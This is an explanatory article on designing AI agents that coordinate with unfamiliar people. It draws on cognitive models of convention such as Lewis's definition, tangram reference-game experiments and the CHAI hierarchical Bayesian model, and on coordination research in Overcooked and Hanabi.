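# Using cognitive models of convention to design AI agents that coordinate with unfamiliar people

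## The problem of coordinating with a stranger

Coordinating with a stranger means acting well together with someone new when the right move for each depends on what the other does. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road have this problem, and so do two cooks who share a kitchen for the first time. People usually manage by starting from what they would expect of anyone and then adjusting to the person in front of them, and cognitive scientists have built mathematical models of how they do it. Machine learning researchers want to build agents (programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal) that can cooperate with people they have never encountered. An agent can be excellent with the partners it trained with and useless with anyone else, often because it relies on conventions that new partners don't share.

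### What a convention is

The standard analysis comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) starts from coordination problems: situations in which agents could fit their actions together in several ways, to everyone's benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the definition in full. Take a population whose members keep facing some situation. A regularity in their behaviour is a convention if five things hold, and if it is common knowledge that they hold (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on):

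1. Everyone follows the regularity.
2. Everyone expects the others to follow it.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone wants universal conformity, provided that all the others, or all but one, conform.
5. Some other regularity, incompatible with this one, would have commanded the same preference if people had been following that instead.

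Driving on the right in the United States is the usual example of a convention. If everyone else keeps right, a driver has good reason to do the same, to avoid a collision. Keeping left would work just as well if everyone did it. Everyone also eats and sleeps, but these are not conventions because they have no equally good alternatives.

Philosophers have attacked nearly every part of this definition, and two of their objections matter for building agents. Tyler Burge (1975) imagined an isolated society whose members believe that their language is the only possible one. Burge argued that their language is still conventional, so its arbitrariness must lie in the situation and not in what its members believe. A trained neural network can therefore follow a convention without representing any alternative to what it does. Cailin O'Connor (2021) and others hold that arbitrariness comes in degrees,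 depending on how likely a solution was to emerge. A stranger has a decent chance of guessing a solution that most groups would have reached. Agent design needs only a looser definition, in which a convention is a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem, rests on mutual expectation, and could have been different.

Coordinating with a stranger is hard because conventions could have been otherwise. In the encyclopedia's example, two people want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's, and neither cares which as long as they meet. If each chooses at random, they meet half the time. With ten restaurants, they would meet one time in ten. Thinking harder about the payoffs does not help, because meeting is worth the same at every restaurant. Knowing what the other person expects would help, but a stranger formed those expectations somewhere else.

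### How two people build a convention

Psychologists study how people get past this problem using repeated reference games. In a reference game, a speaker describes one of several objects so that a listener can pick it out. In the repeated version, the same objects keep coming back. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated two students on either side of an opaque screen and gave them identical sets of twelve cards. Each card showed a tangram, an abstract silhouette made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order, and the other, the matcher, had to put a shuffled set in the same order. The two could talk as much as they liked. Eight pairs did this six times each, with a new order every time.

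One director began by saying that a figure looked like a person ice skating, except with two arms stuck out in front. By the last trial, the director said only "the ice skater". Across all pairs, directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth, and those eight include talk about where the figure went in the sequence. The director's speaking turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The error rate was only 2%. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) gives another example, in which "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" shrinks to "martini" after three to six repetitions.

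These short names are small-scale conventions, because each partner expects the other to use them and a different pair could easily have settled on others. Tangrams suit the purpose because they have no standard names. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) points out that people often describe the same silhouette in wildly different ways. Strangers can still identify most of the figures in the first round because they share a language and, presumably, some habits of seeing. The same paper cites a first-round accuracy of 78% for people in a large public collection of tangram games, where choosing at random among twelve figures would give about 8%.

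Strangers build some of their conventions together, and those conventions are specific to the pair. When experimenters swapped in a new listener after six rounds, speakers went back to long descriptions. Hawkins and colleagues account for this pattern with a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which expectations about each partner draw on expectations about people in general.

### Perfect alone, useless together

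Machine learning researchers usually study coordination in cooperative tasks, where all the agents share the same reward. At each step, every agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the situation, and picks an action. The actions together change the situation and produce the reward, which is a single number. A policy is an agent's rule for acting. It gives a probability for each possible next action, based on everything the agent has observed and done so far. We write $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for the average total reward that policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ earn together.

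The obvious way to train such an agent is self-play. The designer pairs the agent with copies of itself and adjusts both sides until $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ is as high as possible. The dinner problem shows what can go wrong. Each cell gives the reward that both agents receive:

| | Second agent goes to Luigi's | Second agent goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent goes to Luigi's** | 1 | 0 |
| **First agent goes to Fabio's** | 0 | 1 |

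Suppose one training run settles on Luigi's and another, differing only in its random starting point, settles on Fabio's. Each agent gets the maximum score of 1 with its own copy, but the two always score 0 together. Pairing agents from separate training runs is called cross-play. If half of all runs settle on each restaurant, the average cross-play score is 0.5, but the self-play scores don't reveal this because they are all 1. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that learn in self-play to avoid collisions by swerving left or right. Robots from different runs would crash half the time.

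Self-play earned its reputation in chess, Go and poker, where this problem does not arise. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all optimal strategies are interchangeable, and an opponent's mistake only helps. When players share a reward, a partner's mistake can hurt them both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an agent aims for an outcome worth 8, assuming its human partner will play optimally, but the human does something else and both end up with 1.

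The alternative to assuming that a partner is like oneself is to compute a best response, the policy that earns the most with a given partner or distribution of partners $D$:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim D}\,[\,J(\pi, \pi')\,]$$

If 70% of likely partners go to Luigi's, the best response is always to go to Luigi's, for an average payoff of 0.7. Going there 70% of the time, to match them, would earn only 0.58. The optimisation here is easy compared with knowing $D$. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) observe in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that if designers could accurately predict how people will act, coordinating with them would reduce to learning a best response to the prediction.

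### Which strangers?

Researchers use overlapping names for three rather different situations, and the right policy for one can be the wrong policy for another.

Hu and colleagues defined strict zero-shot coordination. In this setting, several designers, such as the makers of different autonomous cars, build agents that will have to deal with one another. The designers may agree in advance on a learning method, but not on the strategies it produces, and they share no labels for actions or observations. Their agents then meet once, with no time to learn. Each agent's partner is therefore a stranger, but one that another designer built for this kind of meeting. The setting also assumes that the task is common knowledge among the agents, which *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) criticises as possibly unrealistic.

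Ad hoc teamwork drops the assumption about who the partner is. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) characterise it by three conditions: the agent has had no chance to arrange anything with its teammates beforehand, it cannot change their policies, and all of them share a common objective, though some may also have aims of their own. The survey's running example is a pickup football match among strangers. The agent can usually learn about its teammates during the task.

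A game with ten levers shows how ad hoc teamwork differs from strict zero-shot coordination. Two agents each pull one lever and earn something only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Each self-play agent will have settled on one of the nine, so an ad hoc agent facing a population of them should also pull one of the nine, for an expected reward of about 0.11. No self-play agent pulls the tenth. But two agents built for strict zero-shot coordination should both pull the tenth lever, since it is the only one that both can single out without labels, and they then get 0.9 every time. Hu and colleagues' training method, Other-Play, finds this solution. Treutlein and colleagues use the example to argue that the two settings call for "entirely different equilibria".

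An agent may also play repeatedly with one person, as in the tangram task. Early rounds give it practice for later ones, so a clumsy first round may be worthwhile if the agent learns from it. *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) describes a related formal problem called few-shot teamwork, in which teams have a phase to adapt to one another before evaluation starts.

The literature uses the term "zero-shot coordination" inconsistently. Mirsky and colleagues class it as a special case of ad hoc teamwork, while Hu and colleagues present it as a separate problem. Many papers use the term for any first meeting, including one with a person. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. This broad use causes no confusion as long as the narrow sense is labeled "strict".

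Human partners look most like ad hoc teammates because they weren't trained with the designer's algorithm, though they become repeated partners if they stay for a second round. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats coordination with people as a specialised form of ad hoc play. People also bring words, habits and labels that the strict setting deliberately removes, and they and the agent adapt to each other. Studying the strict setting may still uncover general principles of coordination, and *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) calls it a stepping stone towards human-AI coordination. That may well be right, but success among agents that share a training method is only indirect evidence of success with people.

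### Overcooked and Hanabi

Most of the experiments use one of two games. Overcooked is a cooking game that Carroll and colleagues simplified for research from a commercial video game. Two chefs move around a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and deliver it, and each delivery earns a shared reward of 20. At every step a chef can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or interact with whatever is in front of it. There are five standard kitchens:

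- Cramped Room, where the chefs easily bump into each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages, where each chef is better placed for a different job.
- Coordination Ring, a loop that both must travel around without blocking each other.
- Forced Coordination, where neither chef can serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit, where passing onions across the counter beats carrying them around it.

Both players in Overcooked see everything, so they have little need to communicate, which limits what researchers can learn from a failure. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents per kitchen and then paired them up. In Cramped Room the agents scored 259 in self-play and 257 in cross-play, but in Counter Circuit they scored 163 and 59. When the researchers changed the training so that games began from situations that mixed pairs had run into, still without training different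 agents together, the Counter Circuit scores rose to 184 and 140. This suggests that much of the original failure came from agents freezing or hesitating in unfamiliar positions, and had little to do with clashing conventions. Conventions may explain part of the remaining gap. Zhang and colleagues found that self-play agents holding an onion in the same spot in Counter Circuit split between those that tend to walk left and those that tend to go up to the pot. OvercookedV2 adds hidden information, so that agents have to read each other's behaviour.

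Hanabi is all hidden information. It is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which, as Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, explain, players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order. On each turn a player does one of three things:

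- Give a hint, which names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Hints cost a token, and the team starts with eight.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card, which may turn out not to fit.

Every correctly placed card is worth a point, up to 25. A third misplay ends the game with a score of zero.

There are too few tokens to describe every card, so good players use conventions to pack extra meaning into their hints. An experienced player who is told that a single card is red will often conclude that it is safe to play, reasoning that there was no other reason to mention it. Agents in self-play invent their own codes. Some learned to use a hint of "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would guess. Bard and colleagues tested two general-purpose learning methods, whose best two-player agents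 averaged 22.7 and 20.6 points in self-play. Agents from separate runs scored barely above zero when paired with each other. Self-play scores have since climbed to 24.61, but they only measure how well agents play with partners that already share their code.

### The decisions a designer faces

The designer of an agent for unfamiliar people must first decide what the agent should expect of a partner it has not yet observed. The way people carry expectations from one partner to the next is a natural guide. In practice, the agent's expectations come largely from its training partners, so the designer must choose that population. The designer must then decide which conventions the agent should have, including whether to remove arbitrary ones and whether to build in the options that people find salient. Once play begins, the agent has to work out what sort of partner it has, either by explicit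 inference or through learned adaptation, and the designer has to set how quickly a few observations should override its starting assumptions.

Training with real people is slow and expensive, so most projects use simulated partners, and the designer needs to know how far to trust them. An agent built on a language model already speaks the partner's language, but it may not form short-lived conventions with that partner. The simple cognitive models of convention come from tangram-naming tasks and may not carry over to messier tasks with many steps, such as working together in a kitchen. The designer also has to find out whether the agent coordinates with people, and which of these choices still make sense when the stranger is another AI agent.

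## How people carry expectations from one partner to the next

An agent's first move with a stranger can only come from what it already expects of people. Human speakers are in the same position whenever they change partners, and Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, measured what they do about it. They reused the tangram task, but after the sixth round a second matcher took over for six more rounds with the same figures. In one version the second matcher had spent the first half in another room, busy with an unrelated task. Directors then used this many words per figure:

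| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First matcher | 40.7 | 19.1 | 13.1 | 11.0 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| Second matcher | 30.4 | 18.1 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 6.7 |

Descriptions only partly returned to their earlier length, at 30 words compared with 41. The saving is mostly in the first round, and after that the two rows are much alike. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark searched the transcripts for directors who announced an old label for future use, such as "let's call this one stair climber from now on", and found none. Their evidence for the first-round saving is weak, with only eight groups and p < 0.07 on the time taken, but later experiments found it too.

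Directors also adjusted their descriptions to what the newcomer had witnessed. The full experiment had 96 students in groups of three, and the newcomer spent the first half in one of four places. Directors began with 15 words per figure for a newcomer who had sat beside them looking at the figures. They used 23 for one who had seen and heard everything on a video monitor, even though that person had the same information and the director knew it. They used 46 for one who had overheard the talk without seeing the figures, which was more than they used for a complete stranger. People's starting point evidently depends on what they believe about the particular listener as well as about listeners in general.

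A model of this behaviour has to learn quickly within a pair, reset most of the way when the partner changes, and carry some of what it learned over to the next partner. Hawkins and colleagues built CHAI (Continual Hierarchical Adaptation through Inference) to do all three. They released it as a preprint in 2021 and published it in *Psychological Review* in 2023.

### The model as a specification

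CHAI describes an agent that plays reference games, sometimes as speaker and sometimes as listener. The agent keeps track of three things:

- $\phi_k$, the lexicon of partner $k$: a table of which objects each word applies to. The function $\mathcal{L}_\phi(u,o)$ equals 1 if utterance $u$ applies to object $o$ under lexicon $\phi$, and 0 if it does not.
- $\Theta$, the community-level parameters, which describe how lexicons vary across people: which meanings are common and how much partners differ.
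- $D_k$, the record of play with partner $k$. Each entry holds the target $o^*$, the utterance $u'$ and the object $o'$ that the listener chose.

The agent needs a theory of how a partner with a given lexicon would behave. CHAI takes one from the Rational Speech Act framework, a family of models in which speakers choose their words by imagining how a listener will interpret them:

$$L_0(o \mid u, \phi) \propto \mathcal{L}_\phi(u,o)$$

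$$U(u; o, \phi) = (1 - w_C)\,\log L_0(o \mid u, \phi) - w_C\, c(u)$$

$$S_1(u \mid o, \phi) \propto \exp\{\alpha_S\, U(u; o, \phi)\}$$

The literal listener $L_0$ picks at random among the objects that the utterance fits. The speaker $S_1$ has a utility $U$ that rewards utterances that lead this listener to the target and penalises those with a high cost $c(u)$, which is usually the number of words. The weight $w_C$, between 0 and 1, sets how much cost counts. $\alpha_S$ controls how reliably the speaker picks the best utterance. At 0 the speaker chooses at random, and at high values it nearly always picks the best one.

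Learning is then a matter of asking which lexicons would make the partner's behaviour likely. If the agent was listening on a past trial, the relevant probability is $S_1(u' \mid o^*, \phi_k)$, the chance that a speaker with that lexicon would have used those words for that target. If the agent was speaking, it is $L_0(o' \mid u', \phi_k)$, the chance that a listener with that lexicon would have made that choice. Multiplying across trials (older trials can count for less) gives the likelihood $P(D_k \mid \phi_k)$, and Bayes' rule does the rest:

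$$P(\phi_k, \Theta \mid D_k) \propto P(D_k \mid \phi_k)\; P(\phi_k \mid \Theta)\; P(\Theta)$$

This is a joint update, so one observation changes beliefs about both the partner and the community. To deal with partner $k$, the agent averages over $\Theta$ and keeps $P(\phi_k \mid D_k)$. To prepare for the next stranger, it averages over the individual lexicons of everyone it has met:

$$P(\Theta \mid D) \propto P(\Theta) \prod_{k} \int P(D_k \mid \phi_k)\, P(\phi_k \mid \Theta)\, d\phi_k$$

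The likelihood is based on a cooperative speaker, so the agent also learns from words the partner did not use. In a game with two words and two shapes, a circle and a square, an agent that hears one word used for the circle will infer that the other probably means the square. If both words could mean the circle, the speaker would have been less likely to choose the one the agent heard.

The agent acts by averaging utility over all the lexicons it still considers possible, weighted by their probability:

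$$S(u \mid o) \propto \exp\Big\{\alpha_S \int P(\phi_k \mid D_k)\, U(u; o, \phi_k)\, d\phi_k\Big\}$$

$$L(o \mid u) \propto \exp\Big\{\alpha_L \int P(\phi_k \mid D_k)\, \log S_1(u \mid o, \phi_k)\, d\phi_k\Big\}$$

$\alpha_L$ plays the same role for the listener as $\alpha_S$ does for the speaker. On each trial, an implementation samples an utterance, samples a choice, adds both to the record, and updates.

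### Why uncertainty makes people wordy

The averaging explains why first descriptions are long. Hawkins and colleagues simulated a game with two objects and four words, in which the speaker can use one word or combine two. At the start the speaker is 55% confident that word 1 applies to the target, and equally confident about word 2. Either word alone would therefore mislead the listener 45% of the time. If the speaker says both, they both point to the target 30% of the time and to the wrong object 20% of the time. The other 50% of the time they conflict, and the listener ignores them and guesses.

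The speaker's utility depends on the logarithm of the probability the listener assigns to the target, so giving the listener a false belief is far worse than telling them nothing. Saying both words makes the worst outcome less likely, which justifies the extra word. After the listener has chosen correctly a few times, each word seems safe by itself, so the speaker uses only one. Across 1,000 simulated pairs, average message length fell from about 1.5 words in the first block of trials to about 1 in the last. The speaker settles on one of the two words by chance, but tends to keep using a word after trying it alone.

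An agent that acted as if the most probable lexicon were true would have said one word from the beginning. It would have been wrong 45% of the time, without having accounted for that risk. A designer who wants the human pattern has to make the agent account for its uncertainty about the lexicon when it chooses an action.

### Two meanings and a handful of partners

CHAI needs a concrete form for $P(\phi_k \mid \Theta)$ and $P(\Theta)$. Hawkins and colleagues treat a partner's meaning for a word as a draw from community-wide proportions, which have a Dirichlet prior:

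$$\phi_k(u) \sim \text{Categorical}(\Theta), \qquad \Theta \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\lambda\alpha)$$

The vector $\alpha$ encodes which meanings the agent favours at the outset. The concentration $\lambda$ determines how much evidence it takes to shift the prior. Their simulations fix $\lambda$ at 2 and add a layer of uncertainty about $\alpha$. In an earlier version, *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (Hawkins, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) instead used bell-shaped priors over graded meanings and found similar results.

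The arithmetic is easy if a word has only two possible meanings, A and B, and the prior treats them alike. With a total concentration of 2, each meaning starts with a count of 1. Suppose the agent has met $n$ partners and is sure that $n_A$ of them used meaning A. Then

$$P(\text{next partner uses A}) = \frac{1 + n_A}{2 + n}$$

Before meeting anyone, the agent gives A a probability of 1/2. After one partner who used A, the probability that the next stranger will use A rises to 2/3. After three such partners, it is 4/5. If a fourth partner then uses B, it drops back to 2/3.

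Real partners also make slips, so suppose that everyone uses their own meaning 90% of the time. After hearing A once, the agent assigns a probability of 0.90 to this partner meaning A and 0.63 to the next partner meaning A. If the same partner keeps using A, the first probability approaches 1, but the second never exceeds 0.67. For predicting strangers, a thousand trials with one person are less useful than a couple of trials each with five people who agree. This is a problem for training an agent on a lot of data from very few partners.

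### Three ways to pool experience

CHAI is an example of partial pooling: the agent learns about each partner separately, but evidence from all of them shapes what it expects of a new one. Two simpler designs leave out half of the hierarchy. Under complete pooling, the agent has one lexicon for everybody and adds every observation to it. Under no pooling, it starts a fresh file for each partner and never compares them. Here is what each design expects in the two-meaning example, after partners who each used A on four trials:

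| Probability of meaning A | The current partner | A stranger, after one partner | A stranger, after three partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| No pooling | above 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Partial pooling | above 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

All three agents look equally good as long as the partner stays the same. If the second partner uses B, one trial with this person lowers the partial-pooling agent's probability for A from 0.67 to 0.18. The complete-pooling agent's probability is still above 0.99, and without some way of forgetting, it would need four B trials to get back to even odds. The no-pooling agent does slightly better than the partial-pooling agent here, at 0.10, but it learns nothing from the many cases in which partners agree.

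Hawkins and colleagues tested the three designs on simulated networks of four agents, 48 networks per design. Every agent played eight trials with each of the other three in turn. The complete-pooling agents did not lengthen their utterances for a new partner, and some persisted with what they had learned from the previous one. Agreement within pairs, measured by whether the two agents used overlapping words for the same object, fell from 99% to 85%. The no-pooling agents started with equally long utterances for every partner, and agreement between agents who weren't currently paired stayed near chance. Under partial pooling, utterances lengthened at the first swap and then started shorter with later partners. Agreement rose between agents who weren't currently paired and did not fall within pairs. They also varied the cost, optimality and memory settings across a wide range, and only partial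 pooling consistently produced both the jump in utterance length at a swap and the gradual carry-over to later partners.

Complete pooling has predicted collective behaviour well in experiments that hide partners' identities, and it suits encounters like those between drivers on a motorway. It is also the only option for an agent that cannot tell its partners apart. But when an agent deals with identifiable people, complete pooling will make it impose one user's habits on the next.

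### Twenty-three networks of four

To see which design people resemble, Hawkins and colleagues recruited 92 people online and put them in 23 networks of four. Each person played a game with each of the other three in turn. A game had sixteen trials, split into four blocks. Each of four tangrams came up once per block, and the players swapped the roles of speaker and listener after every block. They typed freely in a chat box, and after each trial both saw the target and the listener's choice. A coloured avatar marked each partner to make changes of partner obvious.

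The researchers analysed the logarithm of the number of words per description. Hawkins, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Respect the code*, later used nearly the same design with 132 new people in 33 groups, and the results match closely:

| Effect on log description length | 23 networks | 33 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Each further block with the same partner | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| Change from the last block with one partner to the first with the next | +0.43 | +0.50 |
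| First block with each successive partner | −0.20 | −0.16 |

All six coefficients have p < 0.001. If the logarithms are natural, the coefficients in the first column correspond to about 17% fewer words with each repetition, 54% more at a partner swap, and 18% fewer at the start with each new partner. A model with complete pooling cannot produce the increase at a swap, and a model with no pooling cannot produce the decrease in starting length from one partner to the next.

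In the 23 networks, people who had never discussed a figure together also drifted towards the same words for it. Hawkins and colleagues checked whether different speakers' descriptions of the same figure shared any word, excluding common ones like "the". Current partners' descriptions overlapped more than those of people who weren't playing each other, but the gap narrowed over the game (interaction b = −0.85, z = −5.69, p < 0.001).

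Complete pooling also predicts this convergence. It differs because it predicts that agreement within pairs will drop when people move from their first partner to their second, and the data showed no sign of a drop (z = −0.66, p = 0.51). This null result is only weak evidence against complete pooling, since a small drop could easily have gone undetected with 23 networks. The jump in length at each swap is much stronger evidence.

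### To whom, and to what, does a convention carry over?

A two-level model can't represent how people treat some strangers differently from others. Hawkins, Liu and colleagues added a layer between the partner and the population, so that a partner's lexicon is drawn from their group's distribution, which is itself drawn from the whole population's. They assigned each network of four people to a red or a blue team, then asked everyone to describe the figures for a new member of their own team and for a new member of the other. Descriptions averaged 8.0 words for the person's own team and 8.9 for the other. People had used 9.4 words with their first partner, so they treated an outsider almost as if they had no previous experience.

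The effect was smaller than expected because descriptions for the person's own team were longer than predicted. This may be because the teams were distinguished only by an arbitrary colour, which is about the weakest form of group membership, and the newcomers were hypothetical. An agent that will meet nurses and patients, or beginners and experts, would probably benefit from separate priors for each group. The experiment assumed that everyone knows who belongs to which group, but in practice the agent may have to work this out.

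Conventions also carry over from one object to another. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025), each partner in 151 pairs described twenty tangrams alone, played a reference game with the other using ten different tangrams, and then described the first twenty again. Each tangram from the game resembled two that the pair never discussed. Partners' descriptions of these undiscussed figures became more alike, and the more a figure resembled one from the game, the more its description resembled the wording the person had used there. The increase in agreement was small, about 0.03 on a text-similarity scale with a maximum of 1. It appeared even for figures whose lookalikes had been targets only once, and evidence that repetition strengthened it is mixed. Even so, a table of fixed names for fixed objects seems too rigid for storing a pair's conventions.

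Pairs develop broader labels when they don't need to draw fine distinctions. In another experiment, Hawkins and colleagues had pairs build a vocabulary out of nonsense words for eight coloured and patterned shapes. Some pairs always had to tell apart close variants, such as two blue squares of different shades, while others never did. Those who never needed this distinction ended up with an average of 2.3 words that covered two objects each, compared with 0.04 among those who always needed it. CHAI reproduces this difference because, in the model, a cooperative speaker would not use a word that also fitted the other object on display. A label that worked when a pair didn't need fine distinctions may therefore be too vague when they do, even between the same two people.

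### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that people get better at describing tangrams with practice, and so start shorter with each new partner without having learned anything about the community. Hawkins and colleagues concede that a no-pooling model with a practice effect added would fit their length data. They argue against this explanation using the content of the descriptions, because people in the same network converged on similar short labels that differed from those in other networks. An improvement in general skill would not produce that pattern.

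Ji and colleagues used a cleaner control to study why descriptions shorten within a pair. Five of the ten figures in their game were targets in every block. The other five, the controls, were targets only once each, at various points in the session. Descriptions of the repeated figures shortened much more than those of control figures that appeared equally late, so fatigue and general practice explain only part of the shortening.

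Practice with one partner may help people coordinate with the next even if they don't reuse the old convention. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads* (Mohan and Biro, 2026), two players who could not talk saw the same pair of colours and scored if they chose the same one. A pair could solve the game by settling on a shared ranking of seven colours. When people who had done this returned to play with a novice, the pairs that found a ranking took 121 trials on average, against about 175 for pairs of novices. The new rankings were unrelated to the old ones, so the veterans had apparently kept the skill but not the convention. This is only weak evidence against CHAI, because between 42 and 126 days had passed and only 2 of the 21 veterans could recall their old ranking. The veterans also all came from pairs that had succeeded the first time, so they may just have been good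 at the game. Even so, the result suggests that a faster start with a new partner does not prove that an agent has transferred a convention.

Another account relies on priming, in which hearing or using a phrase makes it come to mind more easily next time. Priming surely happens, but Hawkins and colleagues doubt that it is enough. It should lead partners to align on the long description they began with, and it doesn't explain why that description shrinks. In a 1966 experiment by Krauss and Weinheimer, speakers shortened their descriptions even when the listener could not talk, and kept them long when the listener kept making mistakes.

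Simple priming also has trouble explaining what happens when speakers change partners. *The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions* describes a director who had settled on "the bell bottomed jumper" with one partner. Although that phrase should have been freshest in her memory, with a new partner she went back to saying that the figure "looks like maybe" a person jumping, and offered a candle as an alternative. A memory account can explain this if each partner serves as a retrieval cue for the phrases used with that partner. *Global Similarities and Multifaceted Differences in the Production of Partner-Specific Referential Pacts* describes an active debate over whether listeners' expectations come from reasoning about shared knowledge or from memory cues of this sort. Hawkins and colleagues consider the two compatible. In their view, CHAI specifies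 what people compute, and a memory system keyed to partners could be how they compute it.

Simple reinforcement learning, in which an utterance becomes more likely after it succeeds and less likely after it fails, has a similar problem, because rewarding long descriptions should produce more of them. Some versions avoid this by dropping words at random. But when Hupet and Chantraine (1992) asked people to describe the same items repeatedly for an imaginary future reader, the descriptions did not get shorter, and some got longer. People seem to need evidence from a listener before they shorten a description. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate reinforcement learning, which estimates the partner separately from choosing an action, might also explain the findings. So the experiments favour agents that separate these two tasks, but they don't show that the agents must use Bayesian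 inference.

### What stands between CHAI and a working agent

The vocabularies in these simulations are tiny. If each word picks out one object, there are $|O|^{|U|}$ possible lexicons for $|O|$ objects and $|U|$ words. Two objects and four words give 16 lexicons, while twelve tangrams and a hundred words give about $10^{108}$. The researchers could enumerate every lexicon only in their smallest simulations and used random sampling for the rest. They call the full computation "clearly intractable". Any practical agent will need an approximation, such as a neural network that starts from a learned average of past partners and takes a few training steps for each new one.

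Feedback is a more serious obstacle, because faster computers won't help with it. Both players in these games learn the target and the choice after every trial. Even then, they learn different things from a mistake. The listener learns what the speaker meant by the word, the speaker learns how the listener understood it, and each may move towards the other's usage. Outside the laboratory, people often discover a misunderstanding much later or never. In CHAI, an agent without feedback can only keep relying on its prior.

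The match with human data is also qualitative. Hawkins and colleagues aimed to reproduce the direction of the effects over a range of settings, and did not fit the parameters to people's trial-by-trial choices. In the nonsense-word game, people who had to make fine distinctions coordinated more slowly than the simulated agents did. The experiments are good evidence for the structure of the model, but a designer should not assume that a value such as $\lambda = 2$ will suit an agent's real users.

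Hawkins and colleagues derive CHAI from three capacities that they think communication requires. Each can serve as a requirement that an agent passes or fails, whatever its internal design:

1. Represent how much people vary. Before it has observed a partner, the agent's predictions should match the spread of behaviour among people it has never met. If 70% of newcomers use a word in a certain way, the agent should put roughly 70% on it, and it should hedge more where people disagree more.
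2. Learn about the current partner during the interaction. Over repeated rounds with one person, errors and effort should both fall, and they should fall further on recurring items than on new ones. If the tester replaces the partner's feedback with random responses, the improvement should disappear.
3. Generalise gradually across partners. After several partners who share a convention, the agent should start the next stranger closer to that convention than it started the first, but further from it than it ended with the last. One eccentric partner should barely shift this starting point, and when an earlier partner returns, the agent should pick up the conventions it had with that person.

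## Choosing the population of training partners

Designers usually give an agent its expectations of strangers through population-based training, which has three steps:

1. The designer makes a set of partners, usually by training several agents separately in self-play.
2. The designer freezes these partners, so that they stop learning.
3. A new agent plays with partners drawn at random from the set and adjusts its policy to earn as much as possible on average.

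With partners $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, the third step looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi, \pi_k)$$

This is the best response defined earlier, with the set standing in for the unknown distribution $D$.

The best-known early version is Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues tested on Overcooked in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random seed and kept three copies of each: one untrained, one from when it reached half its final score, and one fully trained. The different seeds produced different conventions, and the copies added a range of skill levels without extra training. The partners were frozen, so the new agent had to adapt to them. When agents all keep learning together, they tend to end up playing the same way.

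Different seeds alone were not enough. These are average deliveries per game:

| Test partner | Trained with all three copies | Trained with finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Model of a human player | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

In a study with 114 people, teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more than teams with an agent trained through self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a model of human play (p < 0.001 for each comparison). People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner.

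### The population as a prior

The mix of partners in the set acts as a prior over partners. Suppose the agent can see everything its partner does. After some play, the probability that it is facing partner $k$ is

$$P(\pi_k \mid \text{play so far}) \propto P(\pi_k) \prod_{t} \pi_k(a^p_t \mid s_t)$$

where $a^p_t$ is the partner's action in situation $s_t$. Training never computes this, but a policy with memory that earned the highest possible average would behave as if it did. On the first move there is nothing to multiply, so the agent has only $P(\pi_k)$ to go on, which is $1/K$ if the designer draws partners evenly.

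An agent without memory is worse off. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, write down the world as it looks to an agent that averages over its partners:

$$\bar T(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{b} \pi_k(b \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

Here $T$ is the probability of moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ when the agent does $a$ and the partner does $b$, and $\bar T$ is its average over all the partners. If half the partners always go left and half always go right, the averaged partner goes left or right with equal probability, though no actual partner behaves this way.

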